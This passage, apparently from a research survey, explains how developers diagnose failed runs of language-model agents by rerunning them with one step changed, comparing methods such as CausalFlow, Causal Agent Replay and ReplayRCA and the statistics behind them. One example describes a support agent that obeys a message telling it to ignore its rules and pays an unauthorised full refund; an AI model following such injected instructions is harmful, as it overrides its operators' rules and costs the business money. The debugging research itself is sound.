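which means that every starting point that worked before must still work. Their program divides the starting points into regions, uses formal verification to prove which regions are safe, and rejects changes that endanger those. It repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for a simulated underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for a car that has to climb a hill. The guarantee covers only regions that the verifier could prove safe in the first place, so a region that worked without such a proof could still break.

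*RADIUM* (2024) repairs a policy against a set of predicted failures at once and penalizes distance from the original policy, which makes side effects less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A developer can check for side effects by running the old and new policies from the same starting points and counting how many runs improved and how many got worse. Suppose the old policy crashed in 100 of 1,000 runs. A repair prevents 60 of those crashes but causes new ones in 72 (8%) of the 900 runs that used to end safely, so the new policy crashes 112 times. A developer who replayed only the 100 failures would miss the new crashes.

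## Rerunning a language-model agent with one step changed

An agent built on a language model can write any text, whereas the highway car chooses among only five actions. The agent reads a task, reasons in text, and calls tools such as a search engine or a refund system until it gives an answer. When a run fails, a developer can still go back to one step, change it, and let the agent continue to see whether the result improves. But a language model may respond differently to the same text each time, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the change fixed the failure.

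The researchers in these studies gave instructions and tools to existing language models, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, and did not train them by reinforcement learning. Rerunning works the same way whether or not the companies behind those models used reinforcement learning earlier. AgenTracer was trained by reinforcement learning, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), but it is a model that looks for mistakes in other agents' failed runs.

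### Two successes in ten, then seven

Suppose a customer-service agent has to compensate a customer for a late delivery. At step 12 it opens an outdated refund policy, and at step 40 it pays the wrong amount. The developer restores the state just before step 12 and reruns the agent from there 20 times. In ten reruns, the agent opens the outdated policy again, and it pays the right amount in two of them. In the other ten, the developer makes it open the current policy, and it pays the right amount in seven.

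The estimated effect of the change is 70% − 20%, or 50 percentage points. Without the first ten reruns, the developer would credit the change with all seven successes, although about two would probably have happened anyway.

Twenty reruns are very few. If the change had no effect and nine of the 20 reruns would have succeeded regardless, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 74 percentage points. The same success rates from 40 reruns of each kind would practically rule out chance.

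With that stronger result, the developer could conclude that opening the current policy at step 12 makes this agent more likely to succeed from that point in this task. Step 12 may not be the only cause of failure, since three of the ten changed reruns still failed, and correcting the payment at step 40 might work just as well. The result also would not prove that a general instruction to check every policy's date helps with other customers. A developer who tried 20 steps and picked the best should test that one again with fresh reruns, because the largest of 20 gaps is probably due partly to luck.

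### CausalFlow and the smallest repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for the smallest edit that turns a failed run into a successful one. For each step $s_i$, a language model proposes three corrected versions. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}}\mathbf 1\bigl[V(\tau[i\leftarrow s_i^{(k)}])=1\bigr]$$

where $\tau[i\leftarrow s_i^{(k)}]$ is the run after the program replaces step $i$ with the $k$-th correction and works out the later steps again, and $V$ is 1 if the final answer is right. The score is therefore 1 if any of the three corrections succeeds, and 0 otherwise. From the successful corrections, the program keeps the one that leaves the most words in place.

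| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the program checked success |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | A model's prediction |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% | Running the code |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 146 | 21.9% | A model's judgement |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 335 | 44.5% | A model's judgement |

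In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The paper's MBPP counts contain an error, because the 523 passes and 488 failures it lists add up to more than the 947 problems.

Almost two-thirds of the repairs were on the three benchmarks where the program did not fully rerun the agent, and a language model predicted how the altered run would have ended. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

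A more serious problem is that no reruns keep the original step for comparison. If an agent recovers by itself in a fifth of reruns, there is a 49% chance ($1-0.8^3$) that at least one of three reruns will succeed without any correction. A score of 1 is then weak evidence that the step caused the failure. This matters less for MBPP, where a corrected program either passes its tests or doesn't.

The repairs were also more useful on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, requiring the agent to record its work in structured steps reduced its accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. On MBPP, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, though with larger edits. That method repaired only 17% of failures on SealQA Hard and 4% on MedBrowseComp, so looking for a single faulty step seems most useful in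 long runs with many searches.

Bonagiri and colleagues put the cost at 5 to 15 cents per successful repair. Their totals, which include the original runs, work out to about 5 cents per successful repair for MBPP but 51 cents for SealQA Hard.

### Causal Agent Replay and the chance of a bad outcome

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates how a changed step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. The developer can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. The basic test changes nothing by hand. It keeps all the steps before step $k$, lets the same model write step $k$ again, and runs the agent to the end $K$ times. For a run that ended badly, the estimated effect is

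$$\hat e_k = 1-\frac{\text{number of bad outcomes}}{K}$$

If three of ten reruns from step 12 end badly, the effect is 0.7. Each estimate comes with a confidence interval.

Changing step $k$ also reruns every later step, so a step can have a large effect without being the cause. For example, rewriting a harmless greeting at step 1 gives the agent another chance to pick the right policy at step 12, so the greeting appears to be a cause too. Shah therefore picks the *last* step at which rewriting has an effect clearly above zero, and calls it the point of commitment. The step chosen can depend on the number of reruns, since a small effect at a later step may become clear only with more of them.

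Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Rerunning from the first step reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, and rerunning from the second reduces it to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 points add up to far more than the 91 points there are to explain. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which one could rewrite the steps:

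$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.3)+(0.3-0.09)\bigr]=0.455$$

The second step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. On an artificial example of this kind, the program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and close to zero for a third step that had no influence.

That example and a similar one with a single decisive step are the only tests with known answers, so there is no repair rate to compare with CausalFlow's. Shah also used imitation tools that could do no damage, whereas with real tools every rerun could pay another refund.

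### The step where the failure shows

In one of Shah's examples, a support agent receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the visible failure, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where failed runs were lost. They define the value of a run after $t$ steps as the probability that the agent would succeed if it continued from there:

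$$V(h_t)=P(\text{success}\mid h_t),\qquad \Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. If the refund agent had a 60% chance of success before opening the outdated policy and 20% afterwards, that step cost it 40 points. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues took 47 runs in which an agent had failed to fix bugs in real software and continued them from many different points, 15,576 times in all. They also asked four language models to read the logs and name the first mistake. Only seven of the 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Some of these steps may still have been minor mistakes, because a small drop is easy to miss with as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step. Many of the models' answers were too early in the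 run, so the models were not simply pointing to the visible error.

Starting over once the measured chance of success had fallen far enough raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but starting over at the step a model had named did not help.

Other tests compare a model's answer with a step that a person has labelled or one where researchers have inserted an error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the best known of these tests, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Early methods identified the exact step in about 14% of them. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another, reached 46.0% on runs by automatically designed teams and 29.1% on runs by hand-designed ones. Identifying the responsible agent is much easier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o picked the right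 agent in 60% of the runs by hand-designed teams but the right step in only 7%.

Models score higher at locating errors when researchers insert a known error into a 30-step run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of such errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%. Most of their wrong answers named a step after the error, by a median of eight steps, as would be expected if the models detected the error's consequences first.

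High accuracy can also be weak evidence that a method can locate mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step as the mistake was right for 96% of failures in one set of retail tasks, because nearly all the labelled mistakes were at the end.

A diagnosis from a log is best treated as a hypothesis. *DoVer* (2025) tests such hypotheses for teams of agents. It proposes an explanation from the log, edits a message or plan at a saved point, and resumes the run to see whether the edit helps. The system must be able to save and restore its state, and adding that ability took considerable engineering work.

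### Rerunning the original step as well

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the comparison that CausalFlow lacks. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at a step $t$ of its choice. The original agent then continues five times after $a'$ and five times after its own action $a_t$:

$$\hat\rho=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

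where $Y_j$ is 1 if rerun $j$ succeeds. The replacement can't smuggle in a plan, because the program deletes free-text explanations and shortens other text before the agent continues.

In one run, an agent in a simulated back office paid the right refunds but failed to send the customer a complete email. Several models replaced the email, which raised the success rate by 80 percentage points, from one of five reruns with the original email to five of five. Another model changed the refund just before the email, and none of those reruns succeeded. Three of five had succeeded when the agent repeated its own refund, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 points.

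Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models achieved an average gain of 51.3 points and the worst 32.3, but no two models differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the program restarted the agent at a random step without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so even a useless diagnosis could have looked fairly good without this baseline.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found that complete reruns can be unstable even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Across 536 failures of three multi-agent systems, a rerun from the beginning produced the same failure only 68% of the time. Up to three such reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures, while a single intervention at a suspicious step, with advice about what had gone wrong, repaired 20.2%. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once when rerun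 three times.

Some of the repairs were lucky guesses. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. A rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, without finding the weather records. A developer who counted only correct answers would have thought the fault was gone.

Good comparisons take many reruns. Testing three replacements and the original at each of 60 steps, with ten reruns of each, takes 2,400 reruns for one failure. Shen and colleagues needed 331 on average, because they took more samples only where the chance of success seemed to fall. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a program to predict which steps are worth rerunning. Its five suggestions per run included 93% of the high-effect steps in kinds of runs it had not seen, compared with 73% for a simpler formula. The program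 can help a developer choose where to start, but the developer still has to do the reruns.

### When the restored situation is different

All these comparisons assume that the program can restore the situation as it was before the changed step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states of an environment whose tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The five copies always behaved the same as each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

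The saved files did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored copies all restarted at the same wrong place. Recording that position removed every difference from the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would never have revealed the error, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited copy with the original run and reporting how often they agree. They found no such figure for CausalFlow, Causal Agent Replay or DoVer. In their own test, the differences never changed the final result, so it remains unknown how often this problem leads to a wrong diagnosis.

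*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a replay of the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. Using the documented settings, the researchers reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, they reproduced 68. Most of the gap came from printed text that varied with the expiry times of login tokens. When they ignored printed output, the two methods reproduced 66 and 70 runs. But a live agent reads that output and might react to the differences.

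A replay can pass every check and still differ from the original run. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways, and both versions matched the original on all three measures. They then ran a short program that logged out and tried to use an old login token. The token worked in only one version, because the list of cancelled tokens was not in the database. A corrected step that used the token could therefore succeed or fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's mistake.

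Tools outside the developer's control can change too. In one of the replays by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run. The language model may itself be such a tool. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. A developer can replay recorded responses up to the changed step, but the agent may then make a request that has no recorded response. It is therefore best to alternate reruns of the original and changed steps, so that a change in a service affects both.

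Editing only the agent's history leaves the effects of its past actions in place. If the developer deletes the wrong refund from the history but leaves the payment in the database, the agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. To find out what would have happened without the mistake, the developer has to go back to before the payment or correct both the history and the database.

### Could the agent have known?

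A replacement can succeed and still be unfair to the agent if it relies on information the agent didn't have yet. Suppose the replacement at step 12 is to open the current policy. The agent could have done this if it had already read a list of documents that included the policy. But if the policy was first mentioned at step 30, the replacement relies on hindsight.

CausalFlow's proposals had an advantage because the request for a correction included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. It did not fall on the other two benchmarks.

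In ReplayRCA, the diagnosing model is given the whole failed run and the fact that it failed. Some of its replacement steps make the agent read a document or an order it had skipped, which the agent could often have done without hindsight. Others carry out the correct operation, such as a refund of the right amount, which may depend on facts the agent hadn't yet found. The second kind produced a slightly larger average gain, 46.5 points against 41.1, but the two kinds were used on different failures, so the figures don't measure the value of hindsight.

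In a second experiment by Canale and Soulis, models watched the same failing runs step by step, without knowing the outcome, and could replace one action just before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45.2 points in hindsight to 30.6, while three other models showed no significant difference. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened too early, making the agent read something and then leaving it to repeat its mistake.

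A developer can check for hindsight by showing the proposing model only what the agent had seen before the step. Causal Agent Replay's basic test is another check, because it generates every new version of the step using the agent's own model and information. If the agent opens the current policy in three of 100 attempts at step 12, it could have made that choice but was unlikely to, and clearer instructions might make the choice more common. If the agent never opens it, the developer should check whether anything the agent had read by then mentioned a newer policy.
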